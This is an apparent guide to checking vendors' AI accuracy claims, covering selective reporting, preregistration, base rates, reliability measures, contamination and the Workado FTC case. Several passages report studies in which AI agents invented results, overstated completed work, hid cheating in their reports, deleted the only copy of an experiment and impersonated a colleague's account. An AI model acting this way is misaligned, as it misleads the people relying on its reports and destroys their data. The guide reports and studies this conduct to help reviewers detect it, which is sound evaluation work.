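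An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 reports they checked. The experts often disagreed, so passing this review is only moderate evidence that an analysis is sound. More importantly, the reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper, which described the one model the agent had reported and not the 99 others. They could judge whether the chosen analysis was reasonable, but couldn't tell why the agent had chosen it. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could afford to run many.

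Agents also reach different results when nobody has prompted them with a view. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of stock market data and asked, among other things, whether daily trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6 percent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it had fallen by nearly 5 percent a year. When the question specified exactly what to measure, as it did for one type of trading cost, all 150 agreed on the direction of the change.

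Written reviews from other AI agents did not reduce the disagreement. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports often did, and on measures where they converged, the spread of estimates shrank by 80 to 99 percent. But many agents had adopted the methods in those reports. A vendor whose five evaluation agents all report 95 percent should check whether they worked separately, because agents that had read each other's drafts might agree because they copied each other's methods.

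### Counting the results that an agent could have reported

Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents try many analyses and record all of them. They applied it to an earlier project in which human teams had analysed the immigration data, and found that 13.5 percent of the teams' analyses were among the most extreme 5 percent.

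A reviewer can do something similar with the 24 possible headline figures described above. If the vendor's 95.0 is the highest of the 24, the vendor should explain why that combination of prompt, extraction rule and denominator is the right one. If 95.0 is near the middle, selection among those 24 is not a serious concern.

This kind of count is easy to misuse. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes asking Claude Code to repeat one of her own studies with many variations of the analysis. Claude Code reported the share of variations that gave a significant result. Hullman objects that the variations are not random draws from anything, so the share has no clear meaning. An agent that tried ten nearly identical versions of a successful analysis would raise the share without adding evidence. Much the same objection applies to the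 m-value, which depends on which analyses the agents happen to try. It is best used as a reason to ask questions, and a claim that "95 percent of our analyses confirm the result" deserves more suspicion than a claim about 95 percent of documents.

### Summaries that the logs do not support

Some AI agents go beyond selecting their best result and report results that their own work did not produce. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents analyse three datasets for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. In pilot runs, some agents confidently reported entirely invented results, and others repeated published findings that the model remembered instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore had a second AI model read the full transcript of each run in the main study, including the code and its output. Only 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67 percent, passed. Runs also failed for calculating the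 wrong quantity or omitting the margin of error, so not all the failures were invented results. The failure rate rose from 23 percent with a neutral prompt to 57 percent when the prompt encouraged agents to hunt for supporting evidence.

Pooled accuracy can rise even when agents invent more results, so readers who see only that figure can miss the problem. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two agents tried to reproduce published results. On some tasks the necessary data or code was missing, and the right response was to report that the task could not be done. With neutral prompts, Claude Code did this on all such tasks and Codex on 90 percent. With prompts that pressed for confirmation, the rates fell to 70 percent for Claude Code and 60 percent for Codex, as the agents filled the gaps with plausible values, some of them copied from the published paper. Accuracy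 over all tasks still rose, from 93.4 to 94.1 percent for Claude Code and from 62.1 to 74.1 percent for Codex.

An AI agent's report can reach a wrong conclusion even when its numbers are right. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. A prompt that asked for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's written conclusions but had a much smaller effect on its estimates. It had little effect on Codex. A reviewer who recalculated every number in such a report could therefore still be misled by its opening sentence.

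False claims of completion are easier to detect. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares coding agents' closing messages with the results of tests hidden from the agents, and confirms 13 cases in which an agent overstated what it had finished. In one case, the agent began its message by saying that two functions were in place, and only later mentioned that its own tests had failed because a software package was missing. The hidden test also failed. Two other cases looked like false claims at first but turned out not to be, including one in which the agent had opened its message by stating that the work was not done. Reviewers should therefore read both the full message and the full log before deciding whether an agent's claim is false.

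### Reporting a system at its best

Developers can fairly reply that some selection is legitimate. To measure what a system can do at its best, testers should look for the best prompt and settings, since a clumsy prompt would understate its ability. Safety testers need to do this when they ask whether a determined user could get dangerous help from a model, and one success in many attempts may matter most to them. A buyer who will receive the tuned version of a product also doesn't need the average over the prompts the vendor discarded.

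This defence justifies choosing the best configuration, but it doesn't justify reporting the score that won it the contest. Suppose the vendor tries ten prompts whose true accuracies average 92.2 percent and have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each measured score also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 points, and the best of the ten will typically be 2.8 points above the average, at 95.0. The share of that lead which reflects a better prompt is

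real share = (variance of true accuracies) / (variance of true accuracies + variance due to chance) = 1 / 3.25 = 31 percent.

So the winning prompt is about 0.9 points better than average, with a true accuracy of about 93.1 percent, and the other 1.9 points of its measured lead are luck. The vendor was right to choose it and should now test it again on documents that weren't used to make the choice. The defence fails for a vendor that ran one configuration 20 times, because customers get the same configuration whichever run the vendor reports.

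### Fixing the plan in advance

Most of these problems become much smaller if the vendor writes down its plan before it sees any results. For the example claim, a page would be enough. It should state the assistant's version, the prompt and settings, the documents, the number of runs, the marking rules, the treatment of missing answers, the formula for the headline figure and when a failed run may be repeated. The vendor can send the dated page to the buyer or deposit it with a public registry, so that nobody can quietly revise it later.

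Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a fully specified plan would remove the selection they studied, but also the flexibility that makes agents useful for exploring data. Losing that flexibility matters in research but matters little in an accuracy test, where everyone knows the question beforehand and the agent has nothing to discover. The plan has to be exact, however. "Measure trading volume" would have allowed both of the answers that Gao and Xiao's agents gave, and "measure accuracy on invoices" is nearly as open to interpretation.

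Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way for researchers to show that they did not try everything first and then write the plan. The researcher registers the experiment with a list of eligible models, then runs it on the first eligible model that comes out later, so the prompts cannot have been tuned on that model before registration. A vendor could adapt the idea by registering its test in March and running it on documents that customers receive in April.

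A plan helps little unless someone compares it with what was actually done. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, the agents wrote down their planned analyses before starting. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 models per run on average, but it fitted about 53, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex stayed close to its plan on average, though individual runs varied widely. The human teams also did more than they had registered. Extra analyses can be sensible, but the report should label them as extra and take its headline figure from the planned ones.

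### Counting runs and holding back documents

If the vendor didn't fix a plan, the next best thing is a complete count of its runs. A reviewer who has all the scores can average those from the same configuration. A reviewer who has only the best score and the number of runs can
estimate the average by subtracting the expected gain in the first table from the best score, given an estimate of the standard deviation. For example, a best score of 95.0 from 20 runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average of about 92.2. The count should include runs that an agent started on its own and tests of prompts that the vendor later dropped.

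The most convincing check is a final test on documents that nobody has used. The buyer or an auditor should hold them, and the vendor should commit to one configuration before receiving them. Suppose the buyer supplies 500 new documents of the same types in the same proportions, and the assistant reads 461 correctly. Its accuracy is then 92.2 percent, with a Wilson interval of 89.5 to 94.2 percent, so the vendor's figure of 95.0 percent is probably too high for documents like these. The vendor's earlier choices can't bias this result, even those it has forgotten or never recorded.

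A held-back batch works only once. If the vendor sees the errors, adjusts its prompt and takes the same test again, the 500 documents have helped select the prompt. A buyer who expects several rounds should hold back several batches, or at least withhold the individual results and tell the vendor only whether it passed. The vendor can still learn something about the batch from repeated pass or fail results, so the buyer should also limit the number of attempts.

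### Checking the logs against the summary

Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs help by asking AI auditors to decide whether a piece of automated research contained one of the flaws the team had studied. The auditors were right 51 percent of the time with only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74 percent of the time when they also had the logs and code. That is a large improvement, but the auditors were still wrong in about a quarter of cases, so a person should read the passages they flag and a random sample of those they don't.

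Auditing an accuracy figure largely means comparing the numbers of runs and documents in the summary with those in the logs. The logs should come from the testing software or the hosting company, since an agent's own notes may contain the same mistakes as its summary. Missing documents would reveal the kind of shortcut Agent Laboratory took, and a reported number that appears nowhere in the output may be invented.

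Judging whether a summary is candid takes more care. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, describes a procedure that reviewers could use. It checks the code itself to establish whether an agent cheated, without relying on anyone's opinion. Two AI judges from different companies then classify the agent's final report as explaining the problem clearly, disclosing it partly, leaving it out or misrepresenting the code. The judges aren't told which model wrote the report, and a classification counts only if both agree on it. The service behind one of the judges blocked most of the prompts because they contained another model's reasoning, so that judge had to be replaced. Reviewers who plan to audit logs with an AI model should first test it on a few logs.

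If the vendor's agent is still available, the reviewer can also test it by adapting the swap that Luo and colleagues used. The reviewer copies the log, swaps the scores of the best and worst runs, and has the agent write a new summary from the altered copy. An agent that leaves out a run because of a genuine fault, such as an outage at the hosting company, should leave out the same run both times. If it drops whichever run now has the lowest score, the reviewer should discard its summary and calculate the figure from all the runs.

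## What the errors are and where they fall

Even if the vendor's figure passes every check so far, and the assistant really does read 95 percent of documents correctly, a buyer still needs to know about the other 5 percent. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors are misspelled names or payments to the wrong account, or whether they fall on documents that a clerk would recognise in advance or turn up anywhere.

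### Base rates

Many AI systems look for something uncommon, such as a tumour in a scan or a fraudulent invoice. The base rate is how common that thing is among the cases examined. The University of Cambridge's *Evaluating AI Models*, a guide for researchers, gives the example of a set of medical images, 5 percent of which show a malignant tumour. A program that calls every image benign is right 95 percent of the time but misses every malignant tumour.

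Even a detector that works can give mostly false alarms. Suppose the vendor adds a fraud check that flags 95 percent of fraudulent invoices (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of honest ones (its specificity). If 1 percent of a buyer's invoices are fraudulent, 10,000 of them would typically divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Fraudulent** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
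| **Honest** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The check is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 invoices (95 percent), but only 95 of its 590 alarms (16 percent) are real. It is still useful, because an investigator could find 95 of the 100 frauds by reading 590 invoices instead of 10,000. Accuracy is the wrong measure here, because a check that never flagged anything would be right on 99 percent of the same invoices.

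A reviewer should ask for the four inner counts of this table, because all the usual measures can be calculated from them. Sensitivity, also called recall, is 95/100. Specificity is 9,405/9,900. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95/590. The share of cleared invoices that are honest is 9,405/9,410, or 99.9 percent.

Precision depends on the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

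The same fraud check has a precision of 95 percent if half the invoices are fraudulent, 50 percent if one in 20 is, and about 2 percent if one in 1,000 is. A vendor may well test on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest invoices, which is a sensible way to get enough examples of fraud. The precision it measures will then be far higher than an ordinary buyer gets. The buyer should put its own base rate into the formula, although the result will still be too high if the frauds in the test were unusually blatant.

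Most detectors give each case a score, and the vendor chooses the cut-off above which a score raises an alarm. A higher cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the reviewer should ask for the four counts at several cut-offs. For a system that sorts cases into more than two categories, the equivalent of the four counts is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted category. It shows, for example, whether a mail-sorting assistant mistakes legal notices for invoices or for advertising.

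### Right every time, or most of the time

A single run isn't enough to distinguish two assistants that each score 95 percent but make different patterns of errors. One might always read the same 95 percent of documents correctly and always misread the rest, while the other has a 95 percent chance of reading any document correctly each time it tries. If both read every document ten times, the first will be right all ten times on 95 percent of the documents, and the second on only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰).

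Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that fixed failures are easier to manage, because a developer or user can identify the items involved and address them. If the assistant always misreads faded carbon copies, a clerk can read those instead. This is right when the failures have something recognisable in common. But random errors can also be reduced, by repeating the work. A majority vote over three independent readings would make the second assistant right 99.3 percent of the time, while the first, which fails on the same items each time, would stay at 95 percent however many readings were taken.

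Real systems usually fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 of them every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. If every task had had the same chance of success, about 20 percent, the agent would have failed only about 23 tasks on all eight attempts. Most of its failures were therefore repeatable, though results varied between attempts on more than a quarter of the tasks.

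*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, tests for inconsistency on easy material. A Google team ran 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to get all the variants in a family right on every repeat, those five averaged 85.8 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4.

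That drop is smaller than random errors would cause. A model must give 16 right answers to pass a family, one for each of four tries at four variants. With an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only 61 percent of families, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. All five models scored 100 percent on the lenient version of the measure, which requires only one success in four tries, so they could answer the questions they sometimes got wrong.

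The exam's scores probably understate how consistent models are on everyday questions, because the team started each family from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. This selection matters less for the gap between one try and many, since both figures come from the same questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the two largest kinds as misjudging position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, so a buyer of a document reader shouldn't assume that a slower, more expensive setting will fix misread scans.

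The measure is easy to misread. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes the top score, 92.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as a failure on roughly one in thirteen easy questions. The model actually failed roughly one in thirteen question families, and one error on any variant fails the whole family.

### The same score with different errors

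Consistency also matters when a vendor changes its product. The vendor might replace the model with a compressed copy, which costs less to run because it stores the model's numbers less precisely, and tell customers that accuracy is unchanged. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals, item by item, in 1,707 pairings of a model and a test. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these pairings. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong in those 145 was 7.2 percent, and only 17 pairings had no such changes. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

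Newly correct answers and new errors offset each other in the accuracy total. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of items that changed was 12 percent. In the example claim, if 7.2 percent of the 1,900 documents switched between right and wrong, with equal numbers each way, about 68 of the 95 old errors would disappear and 68 new ones would replace them. The vendor could truthfully report 95.0 percent again, but clerks who had learned which documents to double-check would now be checking many of the wrong ones.

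A product at 95 percent would probably change less than that. On MMLU, the original models' median accuracy was 49 percent, which leaves far more room for change in both directions. Most of the comparisons also involve models from 2023 that volunteers compressed. In the 309 comparisons from one company's newer releases, the median share of changed items was 4.8 percent. Singh took the records as they were, so the results can't show how much compression changes models in general.

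A vendor that wants to claim equivalence has to do more than fail to find a difference, because a small enough test never finds one. It should name the largest difference it considers unimportant, m, and then show that the true difference is smaller. If the two versions are in fact equally accurate and disagree on a share d of the items, the number of items needed for a good chance (80 percent) of showing this is about

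n = 6.18 × d / m².

When d is 7.2 percent, a margin of one point requires about 4,450 documents. The vendor's 1,900 documents are enough only for a margin of about 1.5 points. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none of them had a margin set in advance.

### Severity and rare failures

A misspelled drug name and a tenfold overdose each count as one error in an accuracy figure. Buyers can correct for this by estimating what each kind of error costs. Suppose one assistant makes 50 errors per thousand documents, and each takes $2 of a clerk's time to fix. A second makes only 20, of which 19 also cost $2 each, but the other sends $5,000 to a stranger. Per thousand documents, the 95 percent accurate assistant's errors cost $100 and the 98 percent accurate assistant's cost $5,038. These estimates will be rough, and some harms have no sensible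 price, but using them is still better than treating every error as equal.

Dangerous errors are often too rare to appear in a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5 percent, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if the 1,900 scored documents contained no dangerous error, the rate could be as high as about 0.16 percent. At that rate, a company that processes 100,000 documents a year would face nearly 160 dangerous errors. The rule requires independent trials, so reading 190 documents ten times each doesn't count as 1,900 trials.

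Testing alone falls far short of the standards of safety engineering. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the strictest level of one industrial standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing that by the rule of three would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

An easier way to get some assurance is to limit what the system can do, for example by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new account. Another is to test the kinds of documents where mistakes are most dangerous. Suppose invoices with changed bank details are 2 percent of the documents a buyer receives, and the assistant reads 1,000 of these invoices without a mistake. Its error rate on them is then probably below 0.3 percent, so they would cause a dangerous error in at most about 0.006 percent of all documents. Supporting the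 same limit with a random sample would take 50,000 documents read without a mistake. However, a targeted test covers only the dangers somebody thought of.

Harm can also occur in runs that count as correct. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its tests, so the benchmark scored the run as solved. If an agent can delete files or spend money, a reviewer should therefore read some of its successful runs as well as its failures.

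### Errors over many steps

If a task takes N steps, each with a probability p of being right, and any error makes the whole task fail, the chance of finishing correctly is pᴺ. At 95 percent per step, a 20-step task succeeds 36 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent, the chance falls below half at 69 steps. People often use this calculation to argue that a system with an impressive score will be useless for long tasks.

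It is a mistake to compound a success rate over the steps of a task when the rate already covers whole tasks. If an agent repairs 95 percent of the programs in a benchmark, and each repair takes 30 steps, the 95 percent already accounts for errors made during those steps. Compounding is relevant when the 95 percent is for a single action, or when a buyer plans to chain 20 complete tasks.

Even then, it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Rahman and colleagues tested both assumptions on 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake. In the software and computer-use runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

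Both findings can change the result considerably. Take a hypothetical agent that is wrong on 5 percent of its steps overall, but 12 times as likely to err after a wrong step as after a right one. Its error rate after a right step is then about 3.2 percent. Because its errors cluster, its chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake is about 51 percent, compared with 36 percent if they were independent. If it also recovers from 30.5 percent of the runs that contain a mistake, it finishes about 66 percent of tasks.

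The simple calculation can also be too optimistic. Testers may measure the 95 percent by giving the system each step separately with correct inputs, whereas in a real task mistakes in earlier steps carry over into later ones. Recovery depends on the setting. Agents that wrote software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them rich feedback. Agents that operated computers tended to notice their mistakes but stay stuck.

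*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) gives an extreme example of one early error spoiling a whole run. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It would make no sense to count those turns as either 81 separate errors or 81 correct steps.

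An AI model annotated 95 failed runs. In its annotations, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their errors. But it suggests that a checker who reads the record partway through could save many runs.

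*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which. A reviewer should therefore treat 36 percent as a warning rather than a forecast, and ask the vendor for results on complete tasks of the length the buyer needs.

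### Measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that wrote the comment to NIST, have turned many of these concerns into twelve measures. They group the measures under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Heading | What to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeat each task and compare the runs |
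| Robustness | Effect of tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Count the tasks with violations and grade the harm |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Over many runs, the assistant with fixed failures would score 1 and the one with random failures would score 0.81. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy figure.

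Predictability may be the most useful heading for a buyer. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. In the example claim, an assistant that reported 95 percent confidence on every document would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so its confidence would not help find the errors. If instead 70 of the 95 errors were among the 190 documents with the lowest confidence, clerks who checked and corrected those 190 would leave 25 errors and raise accuracy from 95.0 to 98.7 percent.

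The group measured 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Over that period accuracy rose a good deal, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models coped well with faults in their tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

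This is fairly good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about how reliable agents are today. The study covers two benchmarks with one agent program for each, and companies have since released stronger models. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had also distorted the results, because an agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident when a faulty answer key marked it wrong.

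Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score can hide them too. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that does grave harm (severity 1) on 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) on 4 percent. A reviewer should instead look at the number of violations at each severity level. In the τ-bench results, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

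### The breakdown to ask for

The 95 errors in the vendor example are few enough for one person to read in a day or two. A reviewer should ask for a table that sorts them by type, severity, group and repeatability. Documents can be grouped by kind or by whose they are, since an assistant might misread older people's handwriting more often than younger people's. If people or an older system already do the job, they should process the same documents and be marked by the same rules. The table below uses invented figures and counts each misread document once, under its most serious error.

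| Worst error in the document | Severity | Assistant's errors | Of these, in contracts | Of these, repeated in three runs out of three | Clerks' errors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Name misspelled | Low | 40 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
| Date wrong | Medium | 31 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Clause missed | High | 14 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Amount wrong | High | 8 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Bank account wrong | High | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
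| **Total** | | **95** | **43** | **58** | **62** |

The clerks are more accurate overall, at 96.7 percent, but more than half of their advantage is in spelling. The assistant does about as well as they do on amounts. It misses more than twice as many contract clauses as the clerks, and nearly always the same ones, so running it again won't help and a lawyer should read the contracts. Most of the wrong amounts did not recur in every run, so the buyer could have the assistant read each amount twice and send any disagreement to a clerk. The assistant got two bank accounts wrong and the clerks got one, which is too few errors to compare, since the interval for the assistant's rate runs from 0.03 to 0.38 percent. The buyer would need a targeted test like the one described above to compare them.

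Vendors may use an AI model to sort the errors, which works better with a few broad categories than with many narrow ones. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify agents' mistakes, the models agreed fairly well on ten broad families, with a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the narrowest categories, kappa was 0.30. The 95 errors here are few enough for the reviewer to check the sorting by hand.

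## From test results to actual use

The error table and all the earlier figures describe documents that the vendor collected, but the buyer wants to know about future documents, which its own staff will scan and check. A test score can predict accuracy on those documents only if four conditions hold. The test must measure the ability the vendor claims, and its items must resemble the buyer's cases. Those items, or close copies of them, must not have been in the system's training data. The product and its users must also match the test conditions. A score that passes every check in the earlier sections can still be useless for prediction if one of these conditions fails.

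### The Workado case

From late 2022 until June 2024, the Arizona company Workado, then known as Content at Scale, advertised a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The company claimed on its website that the program was 98 percent accurate, and in some places 98.3 percent, for text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Its customers were mainly marketers, students and other writers, some of whom paid $49 a month.

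The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, looked into where the number came from. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They wanted to detect machine-written academic text, so they trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture, and published all the results. Workado advertised the academic result and ran no tests on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

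| Text in the students' tests | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Academic | Accuracy | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Accuracy (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Share detected | 53.2% |

The last figure, 53.2 percent, is the detector's sensitivity, but it is the one most people quote, usually as the detector's true accuracy. The FTC did so when it announced the case, giving an "accuracy rate" of 53 percent on general-purpose content, and one of its directors compared the product to a coin toss. A coin toss would also flag half of the human text. If half of the non-academic text was by AI, and the last two rows come from the same test, the detector cleared about 96 percent of the human text. A teacher using it would have missed nearly half of the machine-written essays but accused few honest students. The detector's performance was still far below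 98 percent, and the FTC's case doesn't depend on the coin-toss comparison.

Nothing in the complaint suggests that the 98.3 percent figure was measured badly. The students kept their training data out of their tests and defined accuracy in the ordinary way. The problem was that research abstracts don't resemble blog posts, and the students had trained the detector only on ChatGPT's writing.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025. The order bars the company from making any claim about how well its AI-detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" whenever it makes the claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.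 Workado must also keep the test data, any confusion matrices, a record of how it kept training and test data apart, its reasons for thinking the test data suited the expected use, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. A reviewer could ask any vendor for much the same records.

Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC to require Workado to have its detector independently tested. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims was protection enough. So Workado may still test its own product, as long as the tests are good.

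### Matching the test to the claim

Workado's claim and the students' test were at least about the same ability, but claims and tests often concern different abilities. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), recommends asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

How much a test result can support a claim depends on whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as how often a system adds two numbers correctly. A construct is abstract, such as intelligence, and testers can only infer it from other measurements. The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind. Developers have used such scores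 to claim "graduate-level reasoning", which is a construct and needs more evidence than one multiple-choice test. The guide doesn't give a rule for how much more, and probably no general rule is possible.

In the example claim, "reads the total and due date from an invoice" is a criterion, and the vendor's test gives direct evidence about it. "Understands contracts" is a construct, and the vendor's 84.1 percent on contracts might come from picking out names and dates, which would be little help to a lawyer who wants to know which clauses are risky.

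Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test result is evidence about what the tester wants to know. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of AI benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and answered the same set of questions about each. They looked at whether the tasks cover every important part of the ability (content validity), whether the tasks are like real work (ecological validity) and whether the score predicts later performance (predictive validity).

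The results were poor on the points that matter most to a buyer. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5 percent used only artificial ones. Only 17.1 percent randomly selected any of their items from a defined range of tasks, which is the usual basis for generalizing from a sample. About 31 percent of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness.

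Bean and colleagues give an example of how convenient test items can mislead. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it therefore may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. Invoices from a software demonstration could have the same fault if somebody chose them because they print clearly.

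The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out companies' private tests. Some newer benchmarks use paid work.

### Test items in the training data

A model can get a question right because the answer was in its training data. Public benchmarks can leak into that data because they spread across the web, where developers collect training text. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 percent of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely. In the best-known recent case, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified. Smaller vendors can also cause a leak by tuning a product on customers' documents and later testing it on some of the same files.

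If a system has seen a share L of the items, gets a share q of those right, and has an accuracy of a on the rest, then

measured accuracy = L × q + (1 − L) × a.

If the assistant in the example had seen half of the 1,900 scored documents and read all 950 of them correctly, it would have read 855 of the other 950 correctly. Its accuracy on new documents would then be 90.0 percent, not 95.0.

Near copies can cause a similar problem. If a vendor randomly divides its invoices into a training set and a test set, almost every supplier will appear in both, and the assistant will have learned each supplier's layout before the test. A new customer's suppliers may all be unfamiliar. The vendor should put all of each supplier's invoices in the same set, and a reviewer can check this if the item-level record includes supplier names.

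The most direct way to look for a leak is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models at the time barely dropped. So a leak doesn't always inflate scores, and a reviewer who finds one should try to measure its effect before dismissing the result.

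It is hard to make new items exactly as difficult as the old ones. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game from nearly a decade ago that the models know a lot about, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players win about 95 percent of their runs there, compared with 85 percent in the original. So we can't tell from this comparison how much prior knowledge helped Astra with the original, though it clearly wasn't just repeating what it had read about that game.

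Testers can also keep the test items secret, as NIST does in the programme described in the first section. Data owners can give their data to NIST, which tests leading models on it. Participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The first three tasks concern quantum devices, genomics and events in video, so a buyer of a document reader can't use the results yet.

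NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. It hopes some generalization will become possible once it has many more datasets. Keeping test items secret helps with leaks, but it doesn't fix a poor choice of items, such as 1,600 invoices from the vendor that are unlike the buyer's.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

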